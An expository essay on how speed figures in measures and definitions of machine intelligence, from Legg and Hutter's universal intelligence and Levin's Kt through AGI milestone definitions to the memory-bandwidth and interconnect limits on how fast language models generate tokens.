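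AIXI's score is the maximum on the Υ scale. Agents that reached such a maximum could differ only in their speed and in the information available to them. If humans were not far below it, they could understand events in an accelerated virtual world by recording them and replaying them in slow motion. Hutter sees no good reason to place humans near the top of the scale and thinks it unlikely that they are there, although he can't rule it out. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

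### Time charged to the environment

Legg and Hutter do bring time in when they discuss how to turn Υ into a practical test. Such a test needs a substitute for K that a computer can calculate, and one candidate is a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log(running time of p)], over all programs p that produce x

Running time here is measured in computing steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain that it can't be measured in seconds, because an object's complexity shouldn't depend on the speed of the computer. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the number of steps increases the complexity by as much as adding one bit to the program.

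A string of a trillion zeros shows how Kt differs from K. A very short program can print it, so K is small. But printing a trillion symbols one at a time takes at least a trillion steps, which adds about 40 bits to Kt. A longer program can also have a lower total than the shortest one if it runs faster. If a 100-bit program needs 2^30 steps and a 115-bit program needs 2^10, their totals are 130 and 125, so the longer program is better by this measure. Kt is computable because the search for the best program can stop. Once the search has found a program with a total of 125, it can rule out any program that has run for more than 2^125 steps.

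Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt to grade the puzzles in his C-test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14, and the answer is d. People's results correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. The ratings include the running time of the program that generates the sequence, but they don't measure how long the test-taker needs.

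The same would hold if Kt replaced K in the formula for Υ. An environment that took twice as many steps to compute would have half the weight in the sum, but an agent could still take any amount of time over each action.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted the measure for interactive tests. An environment that goes on forever has an infinite total running time, so they count the longest delay between an action and the environment's response within a fixed number of cycles. This keeps the person or machine being tested from waiting hours for each response. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) uses the same measure in tests meant to compare AI algorithms with humans.

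Legg and Hutter's other candidate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. A prior is a probability distribution over what might happen, chosen before seeing any data. A predictor based on K favours explanations with short programs, however long they take to run, while Schmidhuber's prior also penalises slow programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) explains that the prior is so named because, as the data grow, only the computationally fastest explanations that fit them still contribute to the prediction. The paper introduces a related prior based on Kt and proves a limit on its prediction losses when the source of the data is computable in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length.

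The speed prior thus penalizes hypotheses about the environment that take long to compute, but an agent that predicts with it may still be impractically slow. The paper shows that computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in general, and computing the Kt version takes doubly exponential time. If the sequence is computable in polynomial time, these times fall to polynomial and exponential respectively.

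### Time charged to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They argue that ignoring time makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, since a program that blindly tried every possibility might count as intelligent. They note that psychologists distinguish tests of speed from tests of "potential" and place intelligence tests in the second group, because dull people cannot solve many hard problems however long they have. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that this is probably true but consider it a large assumption that speed and intelligence are independent.

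"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test, which the examiner can interrupt at any moment for an approximate score. The longer the test runs, the better the estimate. The test has versions with and without physical time, so the examiner can choose how much speed matters.

Adding physical time makes scoring difficult. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use balanced environments, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and random play has an expected total of zero. Suppose an examiner adds up the rewards an agent earns in ten minutes. An agent that does slightly better than chance could then get a high score by acting very fast. Averaging the rewards per action removes this advantage, but an agent could then act at random until luck gave it a positive average and stop.

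They close the loophole by averaging over only part of the agent's record:

number of actions counted = actions completed × (time of last action / total time), rounded down

If an agent completes 100 actions in the first six minutes of a ten-minute session and then stops, the examiner counts only the first 60. If it stops after one lucky action in the first second, the count rounds down to zero and the agent scores zero.

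This rule makes speed matter indirectly. Suppose two agents always choose correctly and receive a reward of 1 per action, but one needs a second for each action and the other needs 100 seconds. In a session of 1,000 seconds, the fast agent acts 1,000 times and the slow one ten times, and both average 1. Now suppose both must first learn the environment, receiving nothing for 50 actions and 1 for each action after that. The fast agent averages 0.95, while the slow one runs out of time before it finishes learning and scores 0. Acting more often does not in itself raise an agent's score, but an agent that is too slow to gather the experience it needs scores lower. The test measures time in computing steps for the environment, through the adapted version of Kt, and in seconds for the agent.

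Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* had already included time in its definition of an agent in the 1990s. Like Legg and Hutter, it describes an agent as a function from what the agent has perceived to what it does, but its function specifies an action at every tick of the clock. While a program is still computing, its action is "null". A fast program and a slow one that eventually reach the same answers therefore implement different agent functions, whereas for Legg and Hutter they are the same agent.

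Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on a given machine if some program for that machine can produce each action at the right moment. This is a much stricter condition than computability, which requires only that the program finish eventually. A chess program that searches to the end of the game before each move would find the best move every time, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time in a tournament.

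Instead of asking for the best possible action, they ask for the best program that a particular machine can run:

best program = the program l for machine M with the highest expected value V(l, M, E) in the set of environments E

They call an agent with such a program bounded optimal. They note that some program must be the best possible tournament chess player for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, though nobody knows which.

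One of their simpler cases shows that the best program depends on the machine's speed. An agent can use a procedure that takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, or one that takes seven seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The five-second procedure finishes in time in 50% of cases, so its expected value is 0.25. The seven-second procedure finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its expected value is 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the procedures would take 2.5 and 3.5 seconds and finish in time in 75% and 65% of cases. Their expected values would be 0.375 and 0.455, so the slower procedure would be the better program.

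Bounded optimality counts thinking time against an agent to the extent that delay matters in its environment. But it compares a program only with other programs that could run on the same machine. The best program for a slow machine is bounded optimal even if a mediocre program on a faster machine would outperform it. Bounded optimality therefore does not by itself rank minds of different speeds, though the value V does.

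Researchers have also tried to bring such limits into the theory behind AIXI. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes one attempt, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time-embedded intelligence. They intended it as a more realistic alternative to a framework in which the agent has perfect memory and enormous computing resources and can't modify itself.

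### One choice at two speeds

Suppose two agents always make the same choices, but one takes 1 second per choice and the other takes 100. Each correct choice earns a reward of 1. If the environment doesn't change while they think, as in a puzzle with no deadline, both agents receive the full reward. If the reward decays by 1% a second, the fast agent receives 0.99 and the slow one receives 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

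If both agents make the same choices, the fast agent does at least as well as the slow one. The slow agent can rank higher if it uses its extra time to choose better. For example, the slow agent's answers might still be worth 1 before any decay, while the fast agent's are worth only 0.6.

| Value of the choices | World | Fast agent | Slow agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Waits | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
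| Equal | Decays 1% a second | 0.99 | 0.37 | Fast |
| Slow agent's better | Waits | 0.60 | 1.00 | Slow |
| Slow agent's better | Decays 0.1% a second | 0.60 | 0.90 | Slow |
| Slow agent's better | Decays 1% a second | 0.59 | 0.37 | Fast |

The slow agent does better when the decay is below about 0.5% a second, and the fast agent does better when it is above that. Ranking them therefore requires knowing the decay rate as well as the agents themselves.

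Legg and Hutter's formula could accommodate the decaying world if every second counted as a cycle and the agent could send "no action" while it was thinking. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that the original definition implicitly allows this. The slow agent would then send "no action" many times before each choice, so it would be a different π from the fast agent and might have a lower Υ. But someone would have to decide how long a cycle lasts in physical time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that an observation could come every nanosecond or every thousand years, and that choosing a few seconds would tailor the measure to human beings. The choice affects the result here, because with two-minute cycles both agents would answer within the first cycle and tie again.

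## Tests and forecasting milestones that score speed

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected to choosing a clock that would tailor a measure of intelligence to humans. People who write practical tests and forecasts for AI usually do want to measure it against humans, because they are asking when machines will match or overtake people. But they differ on whose time to count, and some well-known measures expressed in hours don't include the machine's time.

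### A tenth of the score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score gives ten broad abilities 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. One of the ten is speed, the ability to perform simple cognitive tasks quickly, which has ten parts worth 1% each.

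| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed (search) | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | 0% |
| Perceptual speed (compare) | Spot the mismatched names in two lists | 0% |
| Reading speed | Read a passage with full comprehension | 1% |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1% |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | 1% |
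| Simple reaction time | Output "a" immediately after reading the instruction | 0% |
| Choice reaction time | Answer L or R depending on where an arrow points | 0% |
| Inspection time | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0% |
| Comparison speed | Say whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger | 0% |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds | 0% |

The model earns each 1% by doing at least as well as the average well-educated adult. Needless delays count against it, so a model that takes a minute to decide whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger can lose the 1% even if its answer is right.

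GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3% for speed, while their total scores were 27% and 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that several of the tests need images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle and GPT-5 handled slowly, and that GPT-5 often took a long time in its "thinking" mode. The need for images or sound doesn't explain the zeros on abilities that an examiner could test with text alone, such as comparing two lists of names.

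The suggested tests for reading and writing mostly measure the speed of prefill and decoding. An examiner can test reading by measuring the time to first token on a 100,000-token prompt, and writing by measuring the rate of output tokens. An adult reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours to read 100,000 tokens. A model that takes one minute and a model that takes four hours would both earn 1%, so the score measures whether a model keeps up with people but not how far ahead it is.

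The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to group tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory treats processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and the speed of physical movement as separate broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues draw mainly on the first two.

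In people, speed on such tests correlates only moderately with general intelligence. The correlation varies with the test but is mostly between about 0.2 and 0.5, which means that differences in speed statistically account for about 4% to 25% of the variation in intelligence scores.

These correlations don't justify the 10% weight, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. It is also doubtful that the human correlation carries over to machines. An operator can slow a model down by putting more requests in each batch, or speed it up with better chips, without changing the model itself. The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the speed score stayed the same, though two models scored on a coarse scale are weak evidence.

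Measuring speed and quality separately creates another problem. An examiner could test a model's reasoning in a slow mode and its reaction time in a fast one. The combined score would then make the model appear to reason well and answer quickly at the same time, although it does not do both in either mode.

### Activities with a clock

Speed also arguably belongs in any sufficiently demanding definition of superintelligence, whatever the psychologists find. Good's definition requires a machine to beat every person at all intellectual activities, and some of these are timed. In bullet chess, each player typically has about a minute for the whole game, and a player who runs out of time normally loses even from a winning position. A machine that played perfect chess but took an hour per move would lose to ordinary club players. If bullet chess is an intellectual activity, that machine doesn't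 meet Good's definition.

A player has 1.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. A language model that takes half a second to produce its first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one could write about 20 tokens in that time, which leaves very little room for step-by-step reasoning.

Many definitions avoid the argument by requiring slightly less. Bostrom requires superiority in almost every field. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, follows Good but requires only that a machine match humans in "many, if not all" intellectual activities. A slow machine could fail at bullet chess and still satisfy either definition. It could also write a fast chess program and have it play, as human programmers have done. This would be an example of Bostrom's indirect reach, and whether the wins belong to the slow machine depends on whether the program counts as part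 of it.

The theory of computation gives a more general argument for including time. Fox relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a clerk with pen, paper and unlimited time could carry out any calculation a computer can. The clerk could therefore match the best chess program by working through its code by hand. Nobody would call the clerk a great chess player, partly because the skill lies in the program, which is also where Fox locates a machine's intelligence, and partly because the clerk would die before making many moves. So when people say that a machine can do what no human can, they often mean that no human could do it in a reasonable time.

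This is a good reason for a definition to include some time limit, but it doesn't show that a faster machine is always more intelligent. Bullet chess requires only enough speed to beat human players, so a machine that already wins every game gains nothing under the definition by moving ten times faster.

### Hours that belong to the human

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, defines AGI using a time limit that applies only to people. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects in images, a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a 1-month AGI at writing a new operating system or making scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would surpass experts at almost everything, because people can usually break longer projects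 into parts. He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs.

In the discussion below the post, Ngo says that the framework compares what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded amount. He sets aside the AI's use of computing power because he expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's supply, though the definition doesn't require this. He extends the framework to groups of n people and says that by superintelligence he typically means a system that beats all 8 billion humans working together for a year. Taken literally, this definition would include a machine that needed a century to beat them, because it sets no time limit for the AI.

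The time a human needs for a task is also hard to define. One commenter points out that the physicist Ed Witten can answer some string theory questions in a second because he has spent years thinking about the subject. Ngo replies that testing an AI on questions an expert has been studying isn't a fair one-second comparison, and that a month of original research counts as a one-month task.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a related measure called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of T succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take humans time T (definition restated in Lifland and Jurkovic, *Timelines Forecast*, 2025). The task's length is used as a proxy for its difficulty.

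Two models with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours can work at very different speeds. If both complete the same 16-hour programming job successfully, one in 20 minutes and the other in two days, their speed factors on that job are 48 and one-third.

A model's horizon depends on how fast the human participants are. If METR timed slower people on the same tasks, the tasks would count as longer and every model's horizon would grow. Lifland's estimates show how much the choice of tasks and timing methods can matter. He thought that fully automating coding might require a horizon of six months on real work, timed with the best humans under strong incentives. He put the requirement at ten years if METR's own tasks and timing methods were extended to that level.

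Lifland and Jurkovic add the condition that the AI must finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human, so the two-day model would get no credit for the job. They say the condition would not have changed METR's published results, and they found that the AIs in METR's data were roughly five times faster than people on average.

### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

The milestone Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting makes much greater demands on speed. Their work supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from April 2025, in which the first major step is the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The definition has several parts:

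| Requirement | Wording in the definition |
|---|---|
| Computing budget | "with 5% of their compute budget" |
| Number of copies | "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers" |
| Speed of each copy, on average | "at 30x the speed" |
| Human comparison | "the company's best engineer" |
| Kind of work | "coding tasks involved in AI research" |

The work includes implementing experiments but not choosing them, and it must cover every human researcher's area of expertise. According to a note in the definition, "the tasks take them 30x less time", but the agents need not write or think 30 times faster than people. The requirement is therefore a speedup in completing tasks, not a rate of tokens per second.

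At a company with 200 research engineers, a superhuman coder would mean at least 6,000 agents. Each would need 16 minutes for a job that takes the best engineer eight hours. If the work could be divided perfectly, the agents would produce as much code as 180,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every engineer on staff.

Lifland and Jurkovic treat the speed requirement as a separate step in one of their forecasts. They first estimate when AI could do the work at human cost and speed, then how much longer it would take to become cheap and fast enough. Lifland's median for the second step is 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range from 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic's median is 6 months, and the professional forecasters at FutureSearch have a median of 13.5 months.

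The evidence behind these figures shows AI capabilities becoming cheaper, which bears more directly on how many copies can run than on how fast each one works. If the price of running a model falls by a factor of 30, the company can afford 30 times as many agents, but each may still take as long as before. A later critique, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, questions the whole gap between the two milestones, arguing that a system that does very well on controlled eight-hour coding tasks might still be very far from doing all of a laboratory's coding at 30 times the speed of its best engineer.

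In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the earlier forecasts, published its *AI Futures Model*, which dropped the multiples of 30 from its main milestones. Its new coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Working alone with 5% of the project's computing power, the AI must keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without any AI. The group describes this as a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder's.

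The definition of a superhuman AI researcher changed in the same way. In the earlier version, the AI had to match the productivity a project's best researchers would have if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. It now has to match the top human researcher's judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

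The group defines artificial superintelligence by quality and gives no multiple of human speed. The system's lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses simpler wording, under which the Automated Coder arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's next update used the same test. The test still compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, but it now depends on which the company would prefer, and the short definition doesn't specify a speed, number of copies or share of computing power.

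Speed still influences that preference, since a company would miss a fast AI more than a slow one, but it isn't enough by itself. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether AI could make software development 10 or 100 times faster before companies could lay off their engineers. This could happen if the AI did most of the work quickly but people still had to do a small part that it couldn't. The company would then keep its engineers because losing them would stop its projects, and the milestone would remain unmet despite the gain in speed.

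### What a speed threshold adds

With no limit on time or cost, a system could pass a quality threshold even if it needed a data centre and a year to write a program that an engineer could write in a week. Such a system would be scientifically interesting but would not change how anybody worked. Limits on speed and computing power move the milestone to the point where the ability becomes useful, which could be half a year or more after it first appears, based on Lifland and Jurkovic's medians.

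Separate requirements for speed and number of copies also ensure that each agent is fast, which a test of total productivity does not. An AI could meet the December 2025 Automated Coder definition by replacing 200 engineers with a few very fast agents, or with thousands of slow ones if they could divide the work. Both would pass, but the fast agents would finish a project much sooner if its steps had to happen in order. The superhuman coder definition requires each agent to be fast.

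The number 30 is arbitrary, however. Nine times as many agents as engineers, each working 100 times faster than the best engineer, would match the total output of the official combination and finish sequential work sooner, but they would fail the definition because there are too few of them. The limit of 5% of the computing budget also makes the milestone depend partly on how much computing power the company has. If the company doubled its computing power, it could run twice as many copies of the same model and might meet the requirement for copies without improving the model.

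A speed threshold is also hard to apply without deciding what counts as finished work. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that an AI that does a month's task in 20 minutes with 80% reliability is clearly superhuman already. At 160 working hours a month, that is 480 times as fast as a person. But one attempt in five fails, so someone has to check each result. If a check takes a person eight hours and the AI tries again after each failure, an acceptable result takes 1.25 attempts on average, or about 10.4 hours. The speed factor is then about 15, roughly half of what the superhuman coder milestone requires, and an AI that answered instantly would raise it only to 16.

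## What limits how fast a language model can think in sequence

A language model needs a minimum amount of time to write each token, because the chips must each time read the model's weights from memory, run every layer in order, and exchange data with each other. Engineers have sped up some of these steps far more than others.

### Reading the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, arranged in large tables called matrices. To produce a token, the model represents its current position in the text as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with some smaller computations in between. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.

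Fetching a network's weights from memory can take much longer than doing the arithmetic. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) gives the example of a small network with 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, whose weights fill about half a gigabyte. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU), the arithmetic for one input takes 1.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), but fetching the weights takes 330 microseconds. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

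This gives a simple lower bound for a single chip:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from memory. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates that Mistral 7B, a model with 7.2 billion weights, reads only about 7.1 billion of them for each token, because it needs just one row of the table that converts tokens into numbers. At two bytes per weight, that is about 14 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a minimum of 7 milliseconds per token for a model of this size, or a maximum of about 145 tokens per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could generate on the order of 10,000 tokens per second.

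The same division explains the speed of models on phones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, on a phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes per second. The ceiling is 19 tokens per second, about what current flagship phones achieve.

### Adding chips

Several chips can each hold part of every matrix and read their parts simultaneously, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Eight chips then have eight times the bandwidth of one. But each chip ends up with only part of each result, so the chips must swap their partial results and add them up before any of them can continue. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. It happens at least twice in every layer, and the delays add up because the layers run in order:

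time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / combined bandwidth + number of exchanges × delay per exchange

In an illustrative case, a model reads 100 gigabytes of weights per token, running on eight chips that each read 8 terabytes per second. The combined bandwidth is 64 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 1.6 milliseconds. If the chips must also exchange data 200 times per token, at 10 microseconds per exchange, that adds 2 milliseconds. Each token then takes about 3.6 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 280 tokens per second.

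| Set-up | Reading weights | Exchanges | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, 10 µs per exchange | 1.6 ms | 2.0 ms | 280 |
| 64 chips, 10 µs per exchange | 0.2 ms | 2.0 ms | 455 |
| 8 chips, 5.1 µs per exchange | 1.6 ms | 1.0 ms | 390 |
| 8 chips, 2.4 µs per exchange | 1.6 ms | 0.5 ms | 490 |

If each exchange between chips takes 10 microseconds, this model cannot exceed 500 tokens per second, however many chips it uses. Cutting the delay to a quarter on the original eight chips speeds it up more than adding 56 chips.

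The two shorter delays in the table are measurements from *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), which timed exchanges on eight H200s, a more recent NVIDIA chip. An exchange took 5.1 microseconds, of which the chips spent 3.15 confirming that their partners were ready or had finished. *SiFAR* let each chip start fetching data before confirming that the others were ready, check afterwards, and repeat the exchange if they had not been. This and two other changes cut the time to 2.4 microseconds.

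In tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 chip and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware less than doubled the speed. With eight chips, exchanging data between them took up 30% of the time. Speeding up these exchanges made the model 18.6% faster.

The formula simplifies by assuming that chips stop reading weights while they exchange data. A well-designed system can fetch some of the next weights during the exchanges. If reading and exchanging overlapped completely in the illustrative case, all the reading would take place during the 2 milliseconds of exchanges, and the ceiling would be 500 tokens per second instead of 280.

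The formula also leaves out the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. The chips have to read this cache as well as the weights for every new token, so generation gradually slows as a model reasons at greater length. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the cache holds 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 for the weights.

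More chips can even make a model slower. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the delay per exchange grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, because results have to make more hops. The formula gives these figures for Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on H100s, the generation between the A100 and the H200:

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
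|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The best number is 26, even for an operator with unlimited money. Past that point, the extra communication adds more time than the faster reading saves.

### One reading for many users

Batching lets a chip read the weights once for many users' requests. In Steinhardt's small network, a batch of 256 inputs needs 256 times as much arithmetic as a single input, but the chip still fetches the weights only once. The arithmetic takes 400 microseconds and the memory traffic 350, and the two can run at the same time, so the batch takes 400 microseconds, compared with 330 for one input. Throughput rises about 211-fold, while each user waits only a fifth longer.

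Erdil defines the critical batch size as the one at which arithmetic and reading take equally long. In the simplest case, a single chip with short texts, adding requests up to that size does not slow the existing users. Beyond it, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so doubling the batch doubles everyone's time per token and the chip produces no more tokens per second.

Real systems slow down sooner. Taneja and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 1 to 256 on eight H200s raised throughput up to 73-fold, but made each user wait more than 3.5 times as long for each token.

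The key-value cache is one limit on speed. Users share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by NVIDIA researchers of the hardware's theoretical limits, reports that for Llama 3 405B with texts of about 64,000 tokens, one user's cache takes 15.75 gigabytes. Caches for 32 users take 504 gigabytes, which is more than the weights take at one byte per weight.

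Batching creates a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, because it makes the chips read more of the model. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them, but different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight and the choices are random, the chips read 12.5% of the expert weights for a single request, about 66% on average for a batch of 8, and nearly 99% for a batch of 32.

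Davies and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3 70B with short texts on 128 chips, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second would improve throughput per watt almost 30-fold. An operator therefore has little reason to run one line of thought at the highest possible speed unless somebody will pay a great deal for the last few percent.

### Steinhardt's square rule

Steinhardt estimated that an operator who accepts 1/k of the usual throughput per chip could make each forward pass k² times faster. Halving throughput would quadruple the speed, and cutting it by 90% would make the model think 100 times faster.

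The rule follows from how matrix multiplication scales. Suppose each chip holds a square block of a matrix, with m numbers on each side, and processes a batch of b inputs. The arithmetic grows with m × m × b, while the data the chip moves grows only with m × m for the weights and m × b for the inputs and outputs. Steinhardt starts with blocks and batches just large enough for the arithmetic to take as long as the data transfers, which keeps the chip fully busy.

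Halving both m and b cuts the arithmetic per chip to an eighth and the data to a quarter. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the step takes a quarter of the original time, and the chip spends only half of that time on arithmetic. Covering the whole matrix takes four times as many chips. Together they process half the batch in a quarter of the time, which doubles total output but halves output per chip. Dividing m and b by k instead of 2 makes the step k² times faster, and each chip does 1/k of its usual work per second.

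This derivation leaves out the fixed delays in starting an operation and sending a signal, which don't shrink with the blocks. Steinhardt acknowledged this and wrote that the rule holds until such delays, about 1 to 2 microseconds, become important. His own figures suggest that this happens early. He estimated that one multiplication on a cluster of A100s would take 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 of fixed delay. For a model with 160 multiplications in a row, that makes 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass. If 3 of 4.5 microseconds shrink according to the rule and 1.5 stay fixed, the gains are much smaller:

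| Throughput given up (k) | Speed-up by the rule | Speed-up with the fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.9 |

Because a third of the original time is not accelerated, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 3. The gain can be larger when the multiplication starts out slower. If it originally took 25 microseconds, halving throughput would make it 3.4 times faster, close to the fourfold gain that the rule predicts. The rule therefore works fairly well for systems that spend nearly all their time moving data, but poorly for systems that are already fast.

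Erdil's 2025 study set out partly to explain why companies don't simply use the rule to serve models at much higher speeds. Its full model includes delays taken from NVIDIA's own software, about 7 microseconds or more per exchange and 4 for starting each operation. Erdil calculated the speed at a sensible compromise between cost and speed, and the highest speed that H100s could reach at any cost:

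| Model | Compromise, tokens per second | Maximum, tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 199 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 189 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 215 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 122 | 2.0 |

For Llama 3 70B, the compromise setting serves 136 requests on 7 chips, while the maximum-speed setting serves one request on 24. The maximum-speed setting is 1.8 times as fast but has only about 1/260 of the throughput per chip. Some of this loss is avoidable, since a slightly larger batch would probably reduce speed very little, but the result is still far from k².

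These limits depend on the assumed delays. Davies and colleagues assume only 1.5 microseconds per exchange, even among 128 chips, and ignore software overheads. In their model, going from 8 chips to 128 makes Llama 3 405B nine times faster, from 86 to 776 tokens per second. Better engineering can evidently recover part of the speed that the rule predicts. Taneja and colleagues measured 5.1 microseconds with standard methods, which is closer to Erdil's assumption, and 2.4 with their improved method, which is closer to that of Davies and colleagues, though they tested only eight chips.

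### The argument for 50 tokens a second

A year earlier, Erdil had made a simpler and more pessimistic argument in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). Erdil points out that no useful step of a language model takes a single tick of a GPU's clock, in response to people who compare the clock's rate of about a billion ticks a second with the much slower firing of neurons. On an A100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next takes 200 to 350. With other overheads, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

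A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer has to do 200 multiplications in a row. If each takes 100 microseconds, a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second. A GPU can process many requests in those 20 milliseconds, but each request can advance by at most one token.

The point about clocks is right, but a model can physically write faster than 50 tokens per second. That figure assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication, which is the time on a chip run efficiently for throughput. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens per second, at a very high cost per token. Splitting each multiplication among several chips also shortens it, as Erdil's later study assumes. That study gives maximum speeds well above 50 tokens per second for all the models in the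 table above.

Later systems also avoided much of the overhead. Normally a GPU starts a separate program, called a kernel, for each operation. Taneja and colleagues used a "megakernel", which combines the entire forward pass into one program, so the start-up delay occurs only once. On eight H200s, it ran Llama 3.1 8B 1.3 times faster than a widely used serving system did, and Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, 2.2 times faster. The Llama model took 1.43 milliseconds per token, or about 700 tokens per second. It is much smaller than the model in Erdil's argument, but dedicated chips have since run larger models even faster. Gwern cites a 70-billion-weight model running at 1,500 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras.

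Several readers had objected at the time. One, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit so that the chip would never have to fetch weights. He estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as one H100 contains. Erdil replied that signals take time to cross so much silicon. He estimated that a brain-sized network with 10^15 circuits would need a chip of about two square kilometres, which even light would take several microseconds to cross. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of smaller chips connected by optical links, with each group of chips handling one layer. But he thought nobody would build this soon, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more money from the same silicon.

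Another reader observed that matrix multiplication needs few sequential steps. Hardware can compute all the products at once, and adding up N numbers in pairs takes about log₂ N rounds, or 14 for a matrix about 16,000 numbers wide. A network with 200 matrix multiplications would need about 3,000 sequential steps. If each took a nanosecond, a forward pass would take 3 microseconds, not counting the time signals spend travelling. No existing machine is nearly that fast, but the calculation suggests that today's speeds depend more on how engineers build and share hardware than on how many sequential steps the mathematics requires.

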